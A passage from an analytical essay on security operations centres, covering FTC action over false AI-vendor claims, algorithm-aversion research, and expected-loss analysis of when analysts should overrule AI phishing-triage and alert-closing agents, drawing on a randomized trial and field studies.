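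Regulators can give vendors more reason to avoid false claims. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

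The proposed settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC also acted against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, the agency alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates.

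Both cases ended in settlements, and neither concerned software for SOCs. The cases may make vendors more careful about specific promises, such as detecting every weapon. A phrase like "industry-leading" is much harder to disprove, so the threat of legal action gives buyers little reason to believe it.

For most claims, analysts should therefore rely instead on the precision measured in their own SOC. A team considering a purchase can get a first estimate from a trial on its own network, provided it uses the settings it intends to keep. Otherwise, the vendor's engineers might tune the product for the trial in ways the team could not maintain.

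A claimed detection rate needs a different check, such as a staged attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two such exercises by the US government's cybersecurity agency. The testers gained extensive control of both organizations' networks, but only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion. The tools, the staff or the networks may explain the difference, so a detection rate from a vendor's laboratory may not apply elsewhere.

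### Oversold and still useful

Exaggerated advertising is only weak evidence about a product. If nearly every vendor exaggerates, exaggeration doesn't distinguish bad products from good ones. An analyst who dismisses a claim of 99% because every vendor makes it cannot also count the claim against the product. If a vendor exaggerates much more than its competitors, though, its other statements deserve more doubt too.

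The Oak Ridge results show that buyers who disbelieve every vendor claim could miss useful protection. A machine-learning tool that catches 40% of new malware catches about ten times as much as the signature-based tools did, even if it disappoints someone who expected 99%. Whether it is the better purchase depends on how much damage the attacks do. Bridges and colleagues estimated that if all malware does equal damage, one of the signature-based tools is the cheapest of the six they compared on cost. If 1% of malware is new, the machine-learning tools start to become the cheaper choice when a new piece can do about $35,500 of damage, compared with $1,000 for known malware.

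Tool 1's alerts would be wrong far more often in daily use than in the test, but each one still multiplies the odds of malware by about 115. An analyst who dismissed these alerts because the vendor had exaggerated would be wrong more often than not.

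## Algorithm aversion and the loss of useful information

Simple formulas often forecast better than experts, yet psychologists have long found that many people prefer human judgment, especially after seeing a formula make mistakes. If security analysts do the same, their distrust lets through attacks that their tools had already detected. The experiments behind this argument are convincing, but their participants had no information that the formula lacked and faced no opponent, whereas security analysts often have additional information and face attackers.

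### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as students' grades and parole violations, and concluded that formulas did better than people. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add the results, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting the success of graduate students. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Algorithms did 10% better than people on average, and they outperformed people far more often than they did worse.

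Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that the experts in these studies were skeptical of the results, and that stories of their skepticism became accepted wisdom decades before anyone tested whether people mistrust algorithms.

Experts who see a formula's forecast often do worse than the formula, even though they could do at least as well by copying it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that compared American judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, although they could consider things the algorithm could not.

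### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 people in total, on when people turn down a better forecaster. In Study 1, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

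Three groups of participants first went through 15 practice cases and learned the true answer after each. One group saw only the model's forecasts, one made only their own, and one did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten cases, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten cases.

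Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, and this also happened in three of the other studies. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and in Study 4 people chose between the model and another participant. The table shows how many percentage points lower the share choosing the model was among people who had seen forecasts from both forecasters than among people who had seen none from the model. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

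| Study | Task | Participants | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | 361 | 40 | 33 |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | 13 | 10 |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | Business students | 354 | 24 | 17 |

The last column reflects worst on the human forecasters, since these people had seen the model forecast more accurately. The 10-point fall in Study 3a was not statistically significant. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the reluctance to use the model persisted under three different payment rules. Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, according to the teaching notes *Replication report resources*.

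People also lost more confidence in the model than in themselves after seeing forecasts. In Study 1, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own, a smaller fall even though their mistakes were larger than the model's. Seeing the model's performance significantly reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's performance significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one.

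Part of the lost confidence was deserved. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed only 6. People who had seen both forecasters expected about 16 perfect answers from the model and about 9 from themselves, though they actually managed 2. Experience had made their beliefs more accurate, and they still rightly thought the model was better. Their mistake was to bet on themselves anyway. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

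The model's advantage was also less clear to some participants than it is in the averages. In Study 1, the model's typical error was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27, a difference that is easy to miss in 15 cases. About a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw themselves do better than the model. On the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, more than 90% saw the model do better, and its use fell much less. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and participants also differed.

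Participants also said they forgave people more readily because they thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This was irrelevant in the experiment, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts. It is more relevant in a SOC, where a colleague who mistakes the nightly backup for data theft can be corrected once, while a model may repeat the mistake every night until someone retrains it. A later section covers learning models that try to explain aversion, including de Véricourt and Gurkan's.

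### Evidence against a general aversion

People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some read that this advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from other people. The researchers measured *weight on advice*, how far people move from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds and changes it to 153 has moved halfway, so their weight on advice is 50%.

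People gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction results, and the researchers on average expected the opposite.

This is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also tended to favor the model, or were indifferent, until they saw its results. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing participants how the model had performed. Eighty-eight percent chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment. That would still be a problem in a SOC, where the alternative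 to the tool's verdict is usually the analyst's own.

People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, people received either one person's guess or an algorithm's average of 314 guesses. Those who received the average gave it a weight of only 34%, although they should have given it nearly all the weight because it combined so many guesses.

Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, so the study is weak evidence that expertise causes algorithm aversion. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, but this result rests on three questions, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event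 that did happen.

People may also judge algorithms harshly because algorithms are new to a job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 1,199 people descriptions of a human or an algorithm that had failed a test. In one study, the human or algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 college applicants who would not graduate. In the other, it missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Some participants read that humans normally did the job, and others that algorithms did. The table shows how many still recommended the human or algorithm for future use.

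| Task | Usual method | Recommended the human that erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

The preference for humans disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. People still considered the algorithm's errors more serious than human errors, but the gap on a six-point scale shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.69 to 0.23 for loudspeakers.

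Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Tariq and colleagues described the usual method as in place for ten years, chosen by 85% of the field and essential to keeping the system running, which are sensible reasons to keep it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by choosing badly. Still, the results suggest that some distrust of machine-learning detections could fade as the detections become routine in SOC work.

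Larger reviews have found that the aversion is small and variable. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were averse to AI by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favorable than one to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

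Another review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. Sorting alerts may seem to fit that description, though perhaps not to analysts who think every network is different. Both reviews study people's preferences, so they can't show whether those preferences were justified.

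Some experiments find no aversion. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge answers to economics questions. They did not favor answers labelled as coming from human economists over those labelled as coming from chatbots. But these participants had not seen either source make mistakes, and in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the algorithm make mistakes produced the aversion.

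*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports that obvious mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally large mistakes that are harder to spot. In two of the paper's four experiments, people avoided another person in much the same way after an obvious mistake. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a reaction to errors that seem stupid. A detector that flags the company's own backup system would look stupid to anyone who works there, even if it is good at finding attacks.

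### When an override counts as aversion

An analyst who overrides a tool is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. The label fits only if three things are true:

- the algorithm is better than the analyst on this kind of case
- the analyst could know that it is better
- the analyst has no additional evidence about the case.

Dietvorst and colleagues designed their experiments so that the model outperformed the participants, who had no information that the model lacked. They also gave most participants in the key groups good evidence that the model was better. Anyone applying these results to a SOC has to check whether each of these conditions holds there.

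An algorithm's average record is a weaker guide in security than in the studies Meehl reviewed, because attackers change their methods to avoid detection. Santillana's detector VX-One, for example, did barely better than guessing on a type of attack absent from its training data. But an analyst may be no better at recognizing a new attack, so overriding the tool is justified only if the analyst's judgment is better on the same cases.

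A better decision must also have a lower expected loss. Comparing only how often the analyst and the tool are right can make dismissing alerts look like good judgment even when it is harmful. An analyst who closes every alert from a detector with 2% precision will be right 98% of the time, but may still lose far more than one who checks them all.

Sometimes nobody can tell from a SOC's records whether the model or the analysts are more accurate. Sophos trained its alert filter on analysts' past decisions. If a company also scores such a model against analysts' decisions, every disagreement counts as the model's error, so the model can't appear more accurate than the analysts even if it is.

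This also limits what an analyst could know. Participants in the business school task learned the truth after every practice case, and a third of those who compared themselves with the model still saw the worse forecaster do better. Analysts often never learn the truth, particularly about alerts they close. A record of checked alerts can still show whether a tool's alerts are worth reading, and an analyst who ignores such a record can't claim ignorance. But the threats a tool misses are so hard to find that an analyst who doubts its "benign" verdicts usually has no good record to consult.

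Analysts have the best reason to doubt an alert when they have evidence the tool lacks. They may know that a colleague is testing a new program, or can phone an employee to ask about a strange login. How strong the evidence must be depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose half of a tool's alerts about large transfers are real, so the odds of theft are 1 to 1. The analyst has no time for a further check and must either close the alert or isolate the machine. If missing a theft does 20 times as much harm as isolating the machine needlessly, closing the alert is the better choice only when the odds of theft are below 1 to 20. The analyst therefore needs evidence that is more than 20 times as probable if the transfer is harmless than if it is a theft.

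A backup schedule might be strong enough evidence to close the alert. If 95% of harmless transfers match the schedule exactly, but only 2% of thefts do, a match lowers the odds of theft from even to about 1 to 48, or a 2% chance. A general feeling that night-time transfers are usually backups is much weaker evidence. If it triples the odds that the transfer is harmless, the chance of theft is still 25%, and closing the alert would be a mistake.

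An experiment on forecasting bicycle rentals shows that human adjustments to a model's predictions can help or hurt. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found that 67 of the 212 people who had access to the model's predictions beat the model, compared with only one of the 68 who worked without them. Counting every departure from the model as aversion would therefore have misclassified some improvements. But people who could adjust the predictions freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model alone.

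Bohlen and colleagues also tested two ways to make people more willing to use the model. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% when they could not adjust them. When people saw an explanation of how the model worked, 64% chose it, compared with 60% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practitioners who complain about black boxes may have good reasons to want explanations, but this result suggests that explanations alone might not make them use a tool more.

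When skeptical analysts investigate an alert they doubt, as they often do, they are still using the information in it rather than overriding it. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had to accept or reject the model before seeing the case or cases they would be paid for, and they could not check a forecast. For an analyst, the closest equivalent to rejecting the model is switching off a tool or closing its alerts unread. An analyst who closes an alert unread has no evidence specific to that case, so only the tool's record or more urgent work can justify the decision.

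### Overriding to look skilled

Analysts might also override a tool they believe. In Weitzner's model, a worker makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's, and the employer sees both forecasts and later learns the truth. Half the workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less accurate. Each worker knows which kind they are, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants the less accurate workers to copy the algorithm and the more accurate ones to use their own judgment.

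This arrangement can't last, because if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove that a worker was skilled, and unskilled workers would start overriding it too. The more they do so, the weaker an override becomes as evidence of skill, and the more their extra mistakes count against them. The increase stops when an unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm gains as much reputation by following it as by overriding it.

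In one of Weitzner's examples, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. If unskilled workers always copied the algorithm, average accuracy would be 61%. Instead they follow their own judgment in more than 98% of disagreements, and average accuracy is 58.5%. The employer would do better to use the algorithm alone. Each worker is acting rationally to protect their reputation, but the unskilled workers' overrides are mistakes when judged by expected loss to the organization.

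The incentive is plausible. Weitzner cites a study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized advice. But the model fits routine triage poorly. Weitzner notes that it applies best to important decisions that are not too frequent, since an employer who sees many decisions soon learns who is skilled. It may fit a senior analyst who decides a few times a year whether to shut down a major system. The model also assumes that the employer always learns the truth, but a SOC often doesn't. Concern for reputation could even lead analysts to follow a tool, if managers blame them more for missing an attack the tool flagged than for missing one it also missed.

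## Who is right when analyst and model disagree

Analysts who overrule a machine-learning tool should do better than if they had followed it if their distrust is well founded, and worse if it is aversion. In the most direct test, a trial of Microsoft's email agent, analysts lost points by overruling the agent when it flagged an email as malicious. Checking the emails it cleared can still be worthwhile if a missed attack would do enough harm. Studies of working SOCs also record disagreements, but they seldom establish who was right.

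### A trial with planted errors

Employees can report suspicious emails to their security team, and most of the emails they report are harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether Microsoft's agent for sorting these reports helps analysts. Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft into three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
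- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The emails it called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious and the other 82 harmless. Analysts could read an email's text and look at screenshots and attachments, but could not change an answer later.

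The agent got all 93 right, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would react. To plant a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also planted false alarms, which were harmless emails with a malicious verdict.

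Every queue contained five malicious verdicts, four of them correct, and 20 benign verdicts, 19 of them correct. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct on a very large sample. These analysts therefore knew how far to trust each kind of verdict, which analysts in a SOC often don't know.

The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts reached the same answer on their own. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the verdicts had no effect.

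| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| Benign, right | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. The two groups did not differ significantly on malicious verdicts. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts without scrutiny, noting that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

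The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the 6-point difference is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 25. The trial shows that benign verdicts swayed analysts, but it can't rule out that malicious verdicts did too.

### Overruling a malicious verdict

Participants scored four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one. Missing an attack was therefore four times as bad as raising a false alarm, and calling an email malicious gave the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. Bono does not report how many points analysts gained or lost by overruling the agent, so the estimates below are new calculations from the percentages in the table. They leave out speed, which also affected participants' pay.

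When the agent classified an email as malicious, the odds of an attack were 4 to 1. Calling the email harmless is worthwhile only if the odds of an attack are below 1 to 4. To overrule the agent, an analyst therefore needs evidence more than 16 times as likely if the email is harmless as if it is malicious.

An analyst's general impression is much weaker evidence than that. Without the agent's help, the control group called 65% of ordinary harmless emails harmless, but also 18% of malicious ones. They were therefore only about 3.6 times as likely to call an email harmless when it was harmless as when it was malicious. An analyst who thinks an email looks fine should still follow the agent's verdict that it is malicious. An analyst who has phoned the supposed sender and confirmed that they sent it may have good enough evidence to overrule the agent, but participants in the trial could not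 do this.

Following all five malicious verdicts would have earned 16 points. The aware group earned about 14.5, because its analysts lost 1.9 points by rejecting real attacks and gained only 0.5 by catching false alarms. Following the agent would have been better at any cost ratio above about 1, so this result hardly depends on the scoring.

These analysts relied too little on the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. The trial also comes close to meeting the three conditions for calling an override algorithm aversion: the agent was more accurate, the analysts knew its accuracy, and they had no information about the email that the agent lacked. But they may have found it hard to weigh an 80% figure against their own impression, a difficulty people might also have with a colleague's advice. The trial did not test this because it had no group that received the same verdicts from a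 human.

### Overruling a benign verdict

When the agent called an email benign, the odds of an attack were 1 to 19. At a cost ratio of 4, an analyst is justified in overruling that verdict if the evidence is at least 4.75 times as likely with a malicious email as with a harmless one. Overruling a malicious verdict takes much stronger evidence.

Following all 20 benign verdicts would have earned 19 points, and the aware group's choices earned about 18.5. Among these emails, analysts found an average of 0.54 attacks and raised 2.7 false alarms per queue, or about five false alarms for every attack found. Their checking is therefore better than following the agent if a missed attack is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

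The next table gives the points under three scoring rules, with each attack found worth 4, 10 or 20 points and each harmless email still worth one. It assumes that participants would have given the same answers under every rule, but they would probably have called more emails malicious if finding an attack had earned them more points.

| Verdicts | Whose answers | Ratio 4 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
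| 5 malicious | The agent's | 16.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| | Aware group's | 14.5 | 35.7 | 70.9 |
| | Control group's | 13.6 | 33.3 | 66.1 |
| 20 benign | The agent's | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| | Aware group's | 18.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| | Control group's | 15.7 | 20.7 | 29.0 |

At a ratio of 10, the best of these policies is to follow malicious verdicts and check benign ones. Above a ratio of about 14, the control group does better on benign verdicts than the aware group, because seeing the agent's verdict leads analysts to miss more attacks. A SOC that is especially concerned about misses might therefore ask analysts to judge some emails before seeing the verdict.

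Under the trial's scoring, the analysts were right to trust benign verdicts as much as they did, despite the 46% miss rate. On these emails, the aware group missed 0.29 more attacks per queue than the control group, which lowered its score by 1.2 points, but it also raised four fewer false alarms, which added 4 points. The same behavior would be a mistake if a missed attack were 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

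Distrust of malicious verdicts therefore has to be judged separately from distrust of benign ones. An analyst who doubts the two kinds equally probably doubts malicious verdicts too much, benign verdicts too little, or both.

### Closing benign verdicts automatically

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as benign, so analysts review only those it flags as malicious. Bono calculated how this would have affected the trial's results by combining the aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's answers on the rest. With an agent that makes no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93 emails, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. About 83% of the gain would come from not reviewing the emails classified as benign.

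Bono argues that skipping the agent's benign verdicts loses little protection, because analysts usually agree with them. But the aware group caught 54% of the planted misses. If the agent detects 80% of attacks, analysts who review only its malicious verdicts would find about 70% of all attacks, compared with about 81% if they also reviewed the benign verdicts.

The control group found 79%. Bono reports that the difference between this and 70% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a SOC.

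The better argument for closing benign verdicts automatically is that it saves time. The aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. The paper labels these figures as seconds, but nobody could open and read an email's files that quickly. Reviewing the 20 benign verdicts therefore took about 37 minutes, or more than an hour for each attack found. Reviewing the five malicious verdicts took about 13 minutes, or less than four minutes per attack.

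But those minutes on malicious verdicts did not improve the analysts' score. The product has people review the verdicts where their review lost points in the trial, and skips the ones where review would have gained points at a higher cost ratio. Analysts may still have good reasons to look at a malicious email, such as finding out who clicked on its link. If the only question is whether to delete it, the trial suggests that it would be better to act on the verdict immediately.

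### What the trial leaves uncertain

The trial is a vendor's study of its own product, a type of evidence that Ndichu and colleagues class as weaker than peer-reviewed tests. Bono also left out 13 responses that scored below 40%, but says that this did not change the overall results. Realistic tests are scarce, though. Only nine of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed used real SOC alerts or a working deployment.

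The study had only 11 malicious emails. Bono made ten planted misses from these and five planted false alarms from harmless emails, so a few unusual emails could have affected the results.

The planted misses were also probably easier to catch than real ones, because the agent had correctly classified all of these emails as malicious before Bono changed the verdicts. A malicious email that the agent misses is more likely to fool a person too, so analysts would probably catch fewer than 54% of real misses. The trial therefore probably overstates the value of checking benign verdicts.

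The share of attacks in the queue matters too. A fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious, compared with about 12% of the original 93. At the 12% rate, if the agent still detected 80% of attacks and 80% of its malicious verdicts were still right, about 97% of its benign verdicts would be right. Checking them would then be worthwhile only above a cost ratio of about 9, and analysts would spend about two hours for each attack they found.

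Finally, participants knew nothing about the company or the people who had received the emails, so the trial can't show how well analysts do when they overrule a tool based on knowledge of their own network, which is their best reason to overrule it.

### How good analysts and agents are elsewhere

Analysts who know their own network still miss attacks. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases made from past alerts in their own SOC. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI. Of their 72 answers, 60 were correct (83%), counting blanks as wrong. Two of the six cases were real attacks. Nine analysts recognized one and ten recognized the other, so they missed about a fifth of the attacks. This is close to the miss rate of Bono's control group, although two attacks are too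 few for a reliable estimate.

Only 22 of the 60 correct answers came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly judged the activity harmless, but only one could explain why. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that an override is wrong. But it does make the override harder to check, because colleagues can't tell whether the analyst noticed information the tool lacked or just had a feeling.

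Agents vary much more. *SIR-Bench* reports that its agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and escalated 85 of 319 false alarms. A benign verdict from the agent therefore divides the odds of an attack by about 25. The paper's estimates for experienced analysts imply a factor of only 5 to 8. However, the analysts' figures did not come from the same cases, and the paper attributes them only to "SOC operational data."

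*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model on alerts that included harmless surprises, such as a reorganization or a holiday. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. Of 39 attacks that the detectors had caught, 12 to 17 disappeared completely from the analysts' queue. A benign verdict from this model lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 1.7 to 2.5.

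Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real. A benign verdict from the first agent lowers that chance to about 0.4%, while one from the second lowers it only to between 4% and 6%. Checking every benign verdict might therefore be essential with the second agent but a waste of the analyst's time with the first.

Analysts can also use the way an agent reached its verdict to decide which benign verdicts to check. Tsegai and colleagues found that their agent design AIDA received at least one empty search result in ten of its 225 investigations of attack alerts. It wrongly closed four of those ten, compared with three of the other 215. But empty results are common in investigations of harmless alerts, so a rule to re-check every closed alert with an empty result might send analysts a large share of all closed alerts. The rule would probably work better if the SOC applied it only where a missed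 attack would do serious damage.

### Disagreements in working SOCs

The field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* shows how disagreements arise in daily work. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared the verdict in each draft with the one the analyst filed:

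| Comparison of verdicts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 72 |
| One side uncertain | 29 |
| Outright conflict | 7 |

In all seven conflicts, the companion labeled the activity malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. The researchers found one clear error by the companion. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's internet address. Malware sometimes uses such services, so the alert linked to an example of such malware as background. The companion reported the example as though that malware were on this computer.

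The researchers considered the other six conflicts judgment calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when traffic from that address matched a malicious pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. If the traffic was a failed attack, the companion was right to call it malicious, and the analyst could still be right that no action was needed. Counting such a case in favor of only one of them would be misleading.

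Local knowledge explained many of the milder disagreements. The companion was uncertain about 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a "tunnel", a connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel would look suspicious in many companies, but students at this university often set them up on their own devices. The analysts knew how common this was, but none of the companion's tools could provide that information.

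On 34 tickets, analysts rejected the companion's conclusion by deleting its recommended action, but they usually kept nearly all the rest of the draft. Counting these tickets only as overrides would greatly exaggerate how much the analysts distrusted the companion.

The study's counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts. This fits the trial, in which analysts were much more willing to agree with a benign verdict once they had seen it. The companion may have been right every time, but nobody independently re-investigated the tickets. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it and saw its reasoning before they decided. The one clear error in seven conflicts therefore doesn't show how often analysts are right when they overrule an AI.

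Sophos has a better way to check the alerts its model would close. Turcotte and colleagues report that the company still sends analysts a sample of these alerts from every category. The model's 1.36% false negative rate comes from this sample. Over six months, almost every attack behind a wrongly closed alert also set off another alert that the model kept open. The two exceptions occurred because the model had learned from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. In those two cases, trusting the analysts' earlier judgment over the model would not have helped.

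Even this sample measures the model against analysts, who may also overlook an attack. Other company records have the same problem. Elastic, which sells security software, says the AI agents in its own SOC went from 60% to 92% correct verdicts. It counts a verdict as correct when it matches the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. It achieved this rise partly by showing the agents how analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days and telling them to treat the analysts' choices as the truth. The agents may have become better at finding attacks, better at predicting analysts, or both. Analysts can also now accept a verdict with one click, which may increase agreement.

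Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, are more explicit about what such labels mean. They tested a triage agent on alerts from a large company's SOC and used analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate as the correct answers. They say these decisions reflect the company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not a universal truth, and that two analysts may legitimately treat the same alert differently. On later alerts, the agent escalated everything that analysts had escalated in three of four scenarios, but only 81% in the fourth. These results measure how well the agent imitates the SOC, so they can't show whether the SOC was right to escalate the 19% that the agent didn't.

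Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 24 people, half of them students, four styles of explanation for an AI's recommendations. They changed their first answer in 12% to 23% of cases, depending on the style. Accuracy was highest with the style that changed the most answers, but Rajhans does not separate cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. When Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2021) gave explanation tools to working analysts, the tools increased trust, but the analysts used them little and did not make more accurate decisions.

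### Whether people should review every alert

If analysts sometimes reject correct verdicts, more human review could let more attacks through. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) show this in a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. Three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of the alerts and confirm 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The system acts automatically on the alerts they do not review.

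| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Reviewing every alert cuts false alarms by a factor of almost 20 but reduces detection from 0.971 to 0.885. This drop follows from the assumptions. Without review, the system would act on every alert, so a reviewer can remove detections but not add any, and one who judges 90% of real attacks correctly will dismiss the rest.

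In the simulation, where 2% of events are attacks, moving from 12% review to full review results in about 1.7 more missed attacks and about 117 fewer needless responses per 1,000 events. Full review is therefore better unless a missed attack is at least 68 times as bad as a needless response, not counting analysts' time.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best to review some alerts but not all. Their model does not support this for a fixed cost ratio. Reviewing one more alert always adds the same expected number of missed attacks and prevents the same expected number of false alarms, so if reviewing one more is worthwhile, reviewing all of them is too. Reviewing only some could be best if analysts started with the least certain alerts or became less accurate as they got tired, but the simulation picks alerts at random and keeps analysts' accuracy constant.

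The assumption about unreviewed alerts matters even more. Many SOCs do nothing about an alert until someone reads it. In those SOCs, the same detectors and analysts would stop only about 11% of attacks if analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, and 89% if they reviewed all of them. Human review lowers detection only where the system would otherwise act on alerts automatically.

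## How a model's visible errors change analysts' reliance

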